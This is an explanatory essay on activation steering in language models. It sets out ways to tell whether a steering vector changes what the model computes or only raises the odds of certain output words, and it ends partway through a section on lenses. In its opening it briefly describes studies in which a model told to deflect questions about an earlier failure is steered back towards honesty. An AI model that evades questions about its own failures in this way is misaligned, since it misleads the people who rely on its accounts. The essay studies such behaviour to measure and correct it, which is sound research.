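# Telling conceptual steering apart from direct pushes on output tokens

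## How an edited activation can change the words a model produces

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or changing the prompt. While the model runs, researchers add a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the next word. Steering vectors exist for refusal, flattery, compassion and many other traits, and honesty has served as a worked example since *Representation Engineering* (2023). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B a role, told it about a failure in an earlier session and instructed it to deflect questions about that failure. When they added an honesty vector near layer 26, a second model scored the answers at about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty, and the text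 stayed coherent.

A result like this has two possible explanations. The vector may have changed something that later stages of the model compute with, such as whether the answer has to match the facts in the prompt. This is conceptual steering. Or the vector may have only made a fixed set of words, such as "true" and "honest", more likely whatever the context calls for, without changing what the model works out. This is a token push. *The Depth of Deception Steering* (Gupta, 2026) raises this doubt about vectors that target deception, and notes that both explanations predict similar results on tests resembling the material that produced the vector. They predict different results when the tests are paraphrased, translated or written with different vocabulary. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model turns its internal numbers into words.

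### From a prompt to a score for every word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 of them. For each token in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in that model has 4,096 coordinates. The stream starts as little more than an encoding of the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the stream at "it" can pick up something from the stream at "harbour" six words earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of these models on what the two parts have in common: both read the stream and add their result to it. If h is the stream entering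 a layer, the stream leaving it is

h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever enters the stream stays there until a later layer writes its negative. A vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer therefore reaches the final layer by default.

After the last layer, the model normalises (rescales) the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, a fixed map that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as turning streams into scores over the vocabulary. Each token has a row in W_U, and the dot product of that row with the normalised stream is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.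 Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 3 to every logit changes nothing, and a token whose logit rises can still become less probable if other tokens' logits rise more.

### How researchers build a steering vector

The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts or answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. The researcher runs both through the model, records the stream at some chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

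v = mean of h over the positive set − mean of h over the negative set.

To steer, the researcher replaces h with h + αv at that layer, where α sets the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early example, took the difference from a single pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, "A" or "B". The method adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios whose honest and dishonest versions differ in a closing instruction. They took their direction from a classifier instead of an average, though it points nearly the same way as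 the difference of means.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, justify averaging by proving that adding the mean difference brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This follows from the fact that a mean minimises squared error. The mean difference also outperformed three other constructions on all seven multiple-choice behaviours they tested. But the theorem is only about distances between activations, so it gives no reason to think that the two sets differ only in honesty.

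The contrasting examples used to build a steering vector often differ in more than the intended concept. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) names length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing among the differences that can end up in the vector. In the data of Panickssery and colleagues, activations always separate by whether the answer letter was "A" or "B", but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the model. The same method also works for single words. Wang and colleagues build a vector that moves a model from "treasury" to "bank", using lists of clues that contain neither word. A vector's label therefore describes what its maker intended, and knowing how the vector was built is not enough to determine what it does.

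### The direct and the indirect effect

The simplest way to measure what a vector does, used in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is to run the model on a prompt with and without the vector and compare the logits. The difference is the vector's total effect, which a little algebra separates into two parts.

Consider one layer above the edit, and write f(h) for everything its attention and MLP add. Without the vector the layer passes on h + f(h). With it, the layer passes on h + v + f(h + v). For a small v, f(h + v) is close to f(h) + Jv, where J is the layer's Jacobian, the table of slopes that gives the change in each output coordinate per unit of change in each input coordinate. The edit therefore leaves the layer as v + Jv: the original vector, plus the layer's response to it. A second layer with slopes K responds to both of these, and the edit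 becomes

v + Jv + Kv + KJv.

The number of terms doubles with every layer, but only one of them is v itself. Let M collect all the responses, so that here M = J + K + KJ. Leaving normalisation aside, multiplication by W_U gives

change in logits ≈ W_U v + W_U M v.

For a vector v added at a middle layer, Gupta derives a direct and an indirect effect on the logits. The direct effect, W_U v, reaches the logits along the residual stream without any later layer processing it. The indirect effect, W_U M v, passes through later attention or MLP layers. The logit lens reads v as words by applying W_U to it, so it shows only the direct effect.

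The formula covers a single position, but an edit at one token can also change the logits at later tokens. This influence is entirely indirect because it reaches them only through attention. If the researcher adds a vector at every position, it directly affects the logits at each one, and attention also carries over effects from the edits at earlier positions.

The direct and indirect effects can both be defined without slopes. If we add the vector but hold every later layer's output at its value from the unedited run, the change in logits is the direct effect. The rest of the total effect is indirect. Path patching applies the same idea to one route through the model at a time.

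### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and starts at (0, 0). The logit for "sea" is the first coordinate, and the logit for "harbour" is the second. A single later layer adds 1.5 × max(0, first coordinate − 1) to the second coordinate. There is no normalisation.

Without an edit, the later layer adds nothing and both logits are 0. Adding v = (2, 0) changes the stream to (2, 0). The later layer then adds 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.5 to the second coordinate, so the logits are 2 for "sea" and 1.5 for "harbour". The direct effect is +2 on "sea", and the indirect effect is +1.5 on "harbour", whose logit v does not change directly.

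If these two were the only tokens, each would start at a probability of 50%. The direct effect alone would raise "sea" to 88%. With the later layer's response included, "sea" ends at 62% and "harbour" at 38%. The logit of "harbour" rises even though its probability falls, so the direct and indirect effects are easier to follow in logits.

A smaller vector, v = (0.5, 0), leaves the first coordinate below the layer's threshold of 1. The direct effect is +0.5 on "sea" and the indirect effect vanishes. The layer's slope at the starting point is zero, so M is zero there too, and a first-order estimate made at the start would put the indirect effect of the larger vector at nothing as well. It would miss the whole +1.5. Moving the starting point changes the picture again:

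| Start | Vector | Direct effect on "sea" | Indirect effect on "harbour" | First-order estimate of the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | +2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Real models show something like this threshold. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended one prompt's residual stream into another's in 50 steps after the first layer and measured how far the output moved. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending "was in", the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, it changed at a steady rate. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after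 longer training. The models had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the paper mentions Gemma as an exception, so how far this holds for current frontier models is uncertain. Where it does hold, slopes at the starting point are little help in predicting the effect of a vector large enough to cross a boundary.

### Normalisation and large vectors

Normalisation complicates the sum even for small vectors. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream z by its root-mean-square size σ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. Differentiating this, Gupta finds that W_U in the formula has to give way to

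W_U · diag(γ) · (I − zzᵀ / dσ²) / σ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and d is the number of coordinates. The bracket deletes the part of the edit that points along the stream, since lengthening a vector makes no difference if the next step resets its length. The division by σ makes any edit count for less in a long stream than in a short one. Both depend on z, hence on the prompt, so even the direct effect of a fixed vector is not quite the same from one text to the next. *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives the same projection and rescaling for normalisation in general, and since these models also normalise the input to each attention and MLP block, an edit meets it again at every layer it passes.

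For a larger vector, direct and indirect effects also stop adding up exactly, because they share one final rescaling. If the edit causes later layers to lengthen the stream, the direct contribution shrinks. Gupta expects the first-order formula to hold while αv is much shorter than the final stream and proposes checking its prediction against the measured change. This seems the right precaution, given how freely people increase α.

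*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies what happens when the added vector αv becomes very large. Later layers receive normalised inputs, so their responses stay bounded while αv keeps growing with α. By the final normalisation, the stream contains little except the direction of v, and the logits approach the same values for every prompt. A vector that works through later computation at moderate strength therefore becomes a direct token push when α is large enough. This may partly explain why Panickssery and colleagues found that text quality fell at large multipliers and kept to a limited range.

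An effect that rises with α and then falls can occur without complicated processing in later layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that has no later layers, only a stream and a decoder. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then declines, because a few tokens with the strongest association to the target take probability from the rest. Tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller α than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments on eleven language models.

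### Route and content are separate questions

An indirect effect need not be conceptual, though discussions of steering often treat the two terms as synonyms. The split into W_U v and W_U M v separates effects by the route they travel. It doesn't show whether an effect favours fixed words or varies with the context as some content would imply. In the two-coordinate example, the later layer produces an indirect effect whose size depends on the starting point, but it only ever raises "harbour", so it is still a token push made through an extra step. An edit to the idea of the coast should instead favour "harbour" after "The ship returned to the", "salt" after "The air tasted of", and "no" when the question is whether the town is landlocked.

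Attention can also deliver a fixed push. An attention head's output at one position is a weighted average of W_OV h over the positions it attends to, where h is the activation at each position and W_OV is a matrix belonging to the head. The weights sum to one, so if v is added at all those positions, the average gains exactly W_OV v, normalisation aside, regardless of the text. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which examines vectors that steer refusal, finds that this contribution has the same direction whatever the input, so it favours the same tokens in the same order. Context can still affect the result if the vector changes which positions the head attends to, or through an MLP's nonlinearities, but an indirect effect does not guarantee that it has.

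Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a single vector that improves mathematical problem-solving in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and placed it just below the last layer. When the vector skipped that layer's attention and entered at the MLP, more than half of the accuracy gain remained; when it skipped the whole layer, accuracy dropped. Much of the effect is therefore indirect and runs through the MLP. Even so, the output shows what looks a good deal like a preference for certain tokens, such as "To" at the start of an answer, "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", line breaks, and the marks that open Python comments.

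A pure token push can also be mistaken for conceptual steering, because its effects can look sensitive to context. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4. This raises a word's probability from 10% to 45%, but a word at one in 100,000 stays below one in 10,000. A constant push towards "harbour" therefore produces the word mainly where it already fitted, and the text reads as if the edit had steered the model towards the concept of the sea. Because the same word turning up in suitable places is weak evidence for conceptual steering, the evidence has to come from different words in different contexts.

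In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that works through meaning should favour whichever letter now stands for the target answer. Averaged over four models, the vectors favoured the old letter over the new one under all five reassignments, by 1.95 to 4.04 on a log-likelihood scale. The effect under the original assignment was 4.63 on the same scale. A weaker preference for the same position in the list remained when X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3 replaced A, B, C, so the push was not tied entirely to one token.

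On a second dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, the vectors followed the meaning under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers on this dataset and about three-quarters of the way up the model on the first, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference. This fits the results on the first dataset, where the old letter had no advantage at half depth and gained one only at higher layers. The experiment gives evidence about what the vectors encode, but not about how their effect reaches the logits. Several layers remain above a vector added three-quarters of the way up, so a preference for an old letter could affect the logits directly or through any of those layers.

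### A pushed word becomes input

The effects described so far occur within one pass through the model, which produces one token. In longer text, an edit can also act through the tokens the model has already picked, because they become part of the context and every later position can attend to them. A push that directly changes only one word can therefore change a whole answer.

Sinii and colleagues measured how much a direct push on output tokens can achieve. They trained a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where its effect within a pass can only be direct because no later layer exists. The vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and one with full training. Its closest match in the vocabulary was "To", and its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When they removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each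 prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

The solutions that followed "To" were better, so the model's reasoning did change, but it changed because the model was conditioning on a different first word. An honesty vector could work the same way, by making an answer open with an admission that the rest of the answer then stays consistent with. To rule this out, a researcher can feed the steered and unsteered models identical text and compare their logits at each position.

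## What the generated text alone can show

Most steering studies use simpler measures than comparing a steered and an unsteered model on identical text. They let the steered model write, then count certain words, compare the logits of two answer letters, or have another language model rate the text. A vector that only pushes output tokens can score well on each of these measures.

A word count can't separate conceptual steering from a direct push on tokens, because pushing the counted words also raises the count. In a multiple-choice test, one option, say "(B)", matches the target behaviour, and the researcher subtracts the other letter's logit from the matching letter's. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) averages this difference at each of seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, fits a line through the averages, and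 calls its slope the vector's steerability. If the matching option always had the same letter, a direct push towards that letter would give a steep slope. Making each letter match on half the questions protects the average, because the push raises the score on one half and lowers it equally on the other. But the score still depends on a single token, and it gives no evidence about what the model would write in its own words. Researchers still use such scores. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), for example, reports gains of 9 to 11 percentage points over an ordinary steering vector in the probability of the matching option.

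A judge model rates whole responses, which sounds stricter. How strict it is depends on the instructions the judge gets.

### How AxBench scores a response

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that several later studies adopt. Its concepts are labels for features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and a researcher can use it as a steering vector. *AxBench* uses 500 labels for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. A typical label is "References to rental services and associated equipment".

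For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. Five of the instructions serve to pick the best strength and the other five to measure it. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: c for the presence of the concept, i for relevance to the instruction and f for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

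which is zero if any rating is zero.

Wu and colleagues explain that without the fluency rating, a model could score well by producing incoherent fragments related to the concept and the instruction. The rating penalizes a vector so strong that the model repeats one word, but not a milder push. The judge's instructions assign a concept rating of 1 to a minimal or awkward mention. A fluent, relevant answer with such a mention scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5 out of 2. Prompting, the best method in the comparison, averages only 0.89 over all its answers, so a vector that regularly inserts one suitable word into normal text would appear to steer very well.

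The choice of concepts makes this easier still. Wu and colleagues say that their labels lean towards individual tokens and miss high-level abstractions. On a separate task, detecting a concept in existing text, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, against 0.942 for the best method with access to activations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the word-counting classifier's performance to statistical quirks of machine-written text. Still, for most of these concepts, certain words are a good guide to whether the concept is present, and a judge has little reason to distinguish the words from the concept.

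Judges also make plain mistakes. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* describes a 2024 case in which a vector filled the text with proper nouns and GPT-4o-mini's coherence rating rose, possibly because of the names. Ratings can also be too low. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found answers that fully matched the target topic but still got a concept rating of 0.

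### Features that promote their own words

SAE features scored poorly on AxBench, averaging 0.165. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes this to how researchers choose features. They usually pick a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model write that word. Arad and colleagues therefore give each feature two scores, both based on ℓ, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's direction.

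For the input score, they collect sentences that activate the feature strongly and note the token in each where the activation peaks. If T is the set of these tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that belong to ℓ) / (number of tokens in T).

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the token in ℓ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With r for its rank, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

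P = (1 − r/|V|) · p, and S_out = P with the edit − P without it.

The vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is close to 1 for any token near the top, so in practice the output score is the probability that the edit gives to one of the feature's own logit-lens tokens.

Two features show the contrast. One in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength has no visible effect on the text. At high strength, the model continues "She saw a" with "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are forms of "hair". At its best strength, the model continues the same opening by describing a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess". At high strength, it produces "hair hair hair".

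Arad and colleagues count the "hair" feature as good steering and the "primary" feature as a failure, but it is less clear which is closer to conceptual steering. The "hair" feature makes the model write "hair", which is what a token push would do. The "primary" feature makes it write "school", which is not among the feature's top tokens, so later layers probably computed it from the edit, as they would when completing the phrase "primary school". Neither result is much evidence for a concept, but a filter on output scores keeps the feature that looks more like a token push and removes the one that seems to work through later computation.

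The same contrast holds across layers. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of both Gemma models, 2,600 in the smaller and 4,200 in the larger. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Both scores are low in between, so they are least informative just above the middle of a model, where some researchers add their vectors, as Tan and colleagues did at layer 21 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

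A few features score high on both. Steering with these features tends to make the model produce words that commonly accompany the top token instead of the token itself. A feature for "contact" yields "lenses", and one for "mission" yields "statement". These words also appear further down in ℓ, so they count as successes, though the texts are hardly about contact or missions.

### How much the filter gains

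To measure steering, Arad and colleagues let the model continue 50 short openings by up to 20 tokens and count how many tokens from ℓ appear in each text. The average is 0.5 to 0.6 without a filter and 1.1 to 1.4 when they keep only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random gives no significant gain. In late layers alone, the unfiltered average is already about 0.8, and the filter raises it to the same range.

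They also ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B. In the table below, LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, ReFT-r1 trains a single direction on labelled examples, and "difference of means" is the usual way to compute a steering vector.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
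| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's headline result is a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the figures of Wu and colleagues. Compared with the unfiltered features in the same experiment, the gain is a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest comes from differences between the two experiments, which used different instructions and different judges (Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Each concept has one feature, so when the filter rejects a feature, it also removes that concept from the average. The remaining concepts may be easier to express in a few words, and the other methods' averages were not filtered this way.

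### Choosing and counting the same tokens

The count of ℓ tokens is close to circular. Arad and colleagues select features because they promote a token from ℓ after one neutral opening, then count such tokens after 50 neutral openings, including the one used for selection. They also set the steering strength to maximise this count relative to perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. The count therefore shows only that a push on one prompt recurs on others. That is useful for anyone who wants the word to appear, but it is also the behaviour that defines a token push.

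AxBench avoids part of the circularity because its judge compares the text with a written label. Language models usually write such labels from passages that activate the feature, without reference to the words it promotes, so selecting features by output score does not guarantee higher ratings. However, the steering strength still comes from the count of ℓ tokens, and when a label names a word or a topic, the judge checks for much the same vocabulary. The AxBench result supports the claim that features with high output scores steer text towards their labels, but it is not evidence that they do more than push tokens.

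Better evidence comes from features that researchers choose without looking at their output. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", based on the share of a post's tokens on which each feature was active. Their full procedure also filters features by Arad and colleagues' output score, but removing that filter lowered performance only slightly. With the matched labels, SAE features in Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA on AxBench for several forums. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations on input text hardly predict good steering, probably because they measured something narrower. Their input score is high for a feature that peaks on the token "primary" but may be low for one that stays active throughout posts about baseball. Choosing features by their activity on posts removes the circularity,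 but the baseball feature is still tested only on topic, and it could pass by directly promoting tokens from baseball's vocabulary.

### What editing the logits alone achieves

If a token push can produce these scores, the natural control is a push without an activation edit. An, Park and colleagues (2026) built one for style in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. They count how often each token occurs in text with the target style and in text without it. From these counts, they compute a fixed score for each token, using the difference in log-odds divided by its standard error. At each generation step, they take the model's 100 most likely tokens and add 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies the odds of those tokens against the other 50 by about 4.5.

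Llama 3.1 8B used this scheme to rewrite news articles for elementary, intermediate or advanced readers. GPT-4o recognised the intended level in 84.5% of the results, compared with 37.1% when a prompt alone asked for the level and 33% by chance. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% with the scheme and 56.7% with a prompt alone. Prompting is a weak baseline here because the model had no instruction tuning. The effect itself still looks real, since three human readers identified the elementary, intermediate and advanced texts with average accuracies of 78%, 63% and 73%. It also depends on which tokens get the bonus. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the scores for advanced text to aim for elementary text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

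A table of token scores can change a text's reading level, even though reading level sounds like a property that a model would have to plan for. The highest scores for elementary text include those for "people", "very" and the full stop, and the highest for advanced text include those for "being", "which" and the comma. A bonus on full stops should make sentences shorter, so the table can change syntax as well as vocabulary. Part of the effect may also build up as the model continues from its own altered words, much as the single word "To" improved mathematical answers in the experiment by Sinii and colleagues. Accuracy peaked at a bonus of 1.5 and fell on either side of it, as often happens with activation steering.

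Some goals seem harder to reach by pushing directly on output tokens. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one. DoLa edits only the output probabilities, although the edit varies with the context. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. For most of the ten models it brought no significant gain, and Qwen 2 72B dropped from 44% to 39%. These results don't establish a limit for all such methods, but a fixed bonus for certain tokens is poorly suited to improving factual accuracy because the words of a true answer differ from question to question.

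The control for a claim about a particular steering vector should match that vector. One could measure the average change the vector makes to each logit over many prompts, then add these fixed changes to the logits without altering the activations. The changes include both direct and indirect effects, so they capture the whole token push, in the sense of an effect that doesn't depend on context. If the control scores as well as the vector, the score is no evidence of conceptual steering. An and colleagues compared their method with prompting and with two methods that rely on auxiliary models, so how activation steering would perform on the same tasks remains open.

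### The pull of the answer letter

In multiple-choice tests, the tokens a vector might push directly are known in advance, which makes a push easier to spot. Tan and colleagues examined vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They randomised which letter stood for the answer that matched the behaviour, both when they built the vectors and when they tested them. Many vectors still worked better when that answer had one particular letter, which was "B" for a dataset on corrigibility and "A" for one on self-awareness. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No".

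Suppose a vector adds c per unit of strength to the matching answer, whichever letter it has, and b to the logit difference in favour of "B". The slope is then c + b where "B" matches and c − b where "A" does. The average is still c, but if b is larger than c, half of the questions move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found several datasets in which almost half the inputs moved the wrong way, and the slopes often fell into two clusters. Which letter matched explained much of the variation in slope in some datasets and little in others. The source of the bias is unclear, since assigning letters at random should have kept it out of the vector.

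Gao and colleagues went further by changing what the letters stood for after building the vector. On their first dataset, the effect mostly stayed with the old letters. In a later analysis, they computed the directions in the residual stream to which the difference between letter logits is most sensitive, and split each vector into a part along these directions and a remainder. The part along them held 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the shift towards the old letters. A second steering method, which edits selected attention heads, gave the same ordering in three models. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the effect again stayed with the old letters on average over four models, but in Qwen it followed the meaning.

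Quite different vectors can also produce good multiple-choice scores. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

Im and Li turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The difference of means ranked first on most datasets and second on the others, much as it had with answer letters. This supports using multiple choice to rank methods, but is weaker evidence that any single vector works in free text. When *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applied settings from binary choices to free text, the results varied by behavior. The average sycophancy rating rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Steering in either direction lowered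 the refusal rating, from 2.62 to 2.25 or 2.51, and raised the hallucination rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08. A vector that has the same effect in both directions in free text does not usefully control hallucination, whatever its effect on answer letters. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) also treats answer letters as unrepresentative of real use and has a judge score open responses.

### Tests that a token push should fail

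To separate the two explanations by behaviour, a test must make the concept and the pushed tokens call for different outputs. The mildest approach is to reword the prompt. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour and found that vectors which worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average and less predictably in Qwen. But the answers were still letters or "Yes" and "No", and a push on those tokens would work however the prompt was worded, so a paraphrase test has to change the expected answer as well as the question.

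Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report that steering can carry over between languages. Switching languages changes nearly every word of the answer, but a single direction can push a word and its translations at once. In the token lists that Arad and colleagues print, ℓ for the "contact" feature includes the German "Kontakt" and the Spanish "contacto", and ℓ for a feature about "have" includes Greek, Dutch and Italian forms of the verb. Success in German is therefore weak evidence of conceptual steering until the researcher has checked which German words the vector promotes directly.

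A researcher can also ban the obvious words by setting their logits so low that the model never picks them. If banning "hair" and its variants returns the text to normal, the "hair" feature's vector was pushing those words. If the text still mentions combs, barbers or split ends, the vector may be steering the concept, or it may be giving words like "comb" a smaller direct push, since ℓ is only the top 20 of a ranking that covers the whole vocabulary. Running the matched logit control under the same ban distinguishes these explanations. Neither AxBench nor the experiments of Arad and colleagues include such a ban.

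Wang and colleagues trained vectors on clue lists that omit the target word, such as "bank", but allowed the word in the output. On sentences where the target word was already the likely continuation, these vectors scored 1.28 out of 2 for moving the text towards it, against 0.43 for a vector of equal length made from the word's input embedding. Their score fell to 0.66 where a related word was expected and 0.18 where the sentence was about something else. Wang and colleagues interpret this ordering as precision. A constant bonus to the logit of "bank" would produce the same ordering, because it has most effect where the word is already plausible. The comparison with the input embedding doesn't rule out such a bonus, because adding the embedding in a middle layer may not raise the word's logit. The results therefore show that a vector can learn to promote a word absent from its training prompts,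 but not how it does so.

The most demanding test uses tasks whose right answer never names the concept. The researcher can choose yes-or-no questions so that the concept implies "yes" half the time, and a push on either word then gains nothing on average. Reassigning the answer letters works on the same principle, since only the key in the prompt connects "A" with goodness. On the dataset about good and bad actions, Gao and colleagues' vectors mostly followed the current meaning of the letters. A fixed bonus for one letter cannot do that, because the favoured letter changes with the key.

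## Reading a steering vector with the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens

For many concepts, it is hard to write behavioural tests that separate the concept from the pushed words. The steering vector itself can provide further evidence. It has as many coordinates as the residual stream, so a researcher can score it against every token in the vocabulary and read the top-scoring words. Three methods, known as lenses, do this, but they measure different things. The logit lens finds words that the vector pushes directly, the tuned lens finds words that tend to follow when the model is in a similar state, and the Jacobian lens finds words that later layers tend to produce in response to the vector.

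### The logit lens

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, credit the logit lens to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It takes the residual stream h at some layer and applies the model's final steps early:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. After the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens first shows words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

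The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction at this layer as at the output. Belrose and colleagues tested this assumption when they developed the tuned lens in 2023. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), they found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

These faults are serious in a tool for finding out what an activation contains, but they matter less for measuring the direct effect of a steering vector v, which W_U v estimates at any depth. If the top tokens for a vector at layer 5 are a meaningless assortment, those are the tokens it pushes directly. The vector may still encode a concept that layer 6 can use.

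### A vector is not a whole activation

The lens formulas take a whole activation h, but a steering vector v is only an addition to one. If v replaces h, the normalisation scales it up to the length of a full activation, as if the model had computed nothing else. The resulting probabilities mean little, so researchers usually drop the normalisation and the softmax and rank tokens by W_U v.

This ranking only approximates the direct effect. Multiplying out Gupta's formula for RMSNorm gives

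direct change in logits ≈ W_U diag(γ) v / σ − c · (current logits), where c = zᵀv / |z|².

The first term ranks tokens in the same order for every prompt, because σ only scales it. It includes the learned gain γ, which can change that order but is missing from the plain product W_U v. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes the gain when it defines a direction for each token. The second term depends on the prompt. If v points partly along the stream z, c is positive and this term lowers the highest current logits the most.

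Researchers also score the match between a vector and a token in different ways. A dot product favours tokens with long rows in W_U, while cosine similarity removes that advantage. The model computes logits with the dot product, so cosine similarity is better for finding the tokens whose rows a vector resembles than for finding the tokens whose logits it raises most. With either method, one token's score means little without the scores of the others, because only differences between logits affect the output probabilities.

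### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for the way directions change between layers. Each layer gets a matrix A and a constant vector b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)).

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) takes its version from Belrose and colleagues, in which A starts as the identity matrix. Training then adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

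For an added vector, the constant cancels before normalisation:

(A(h + v) + b) − (A h + b) = A v.

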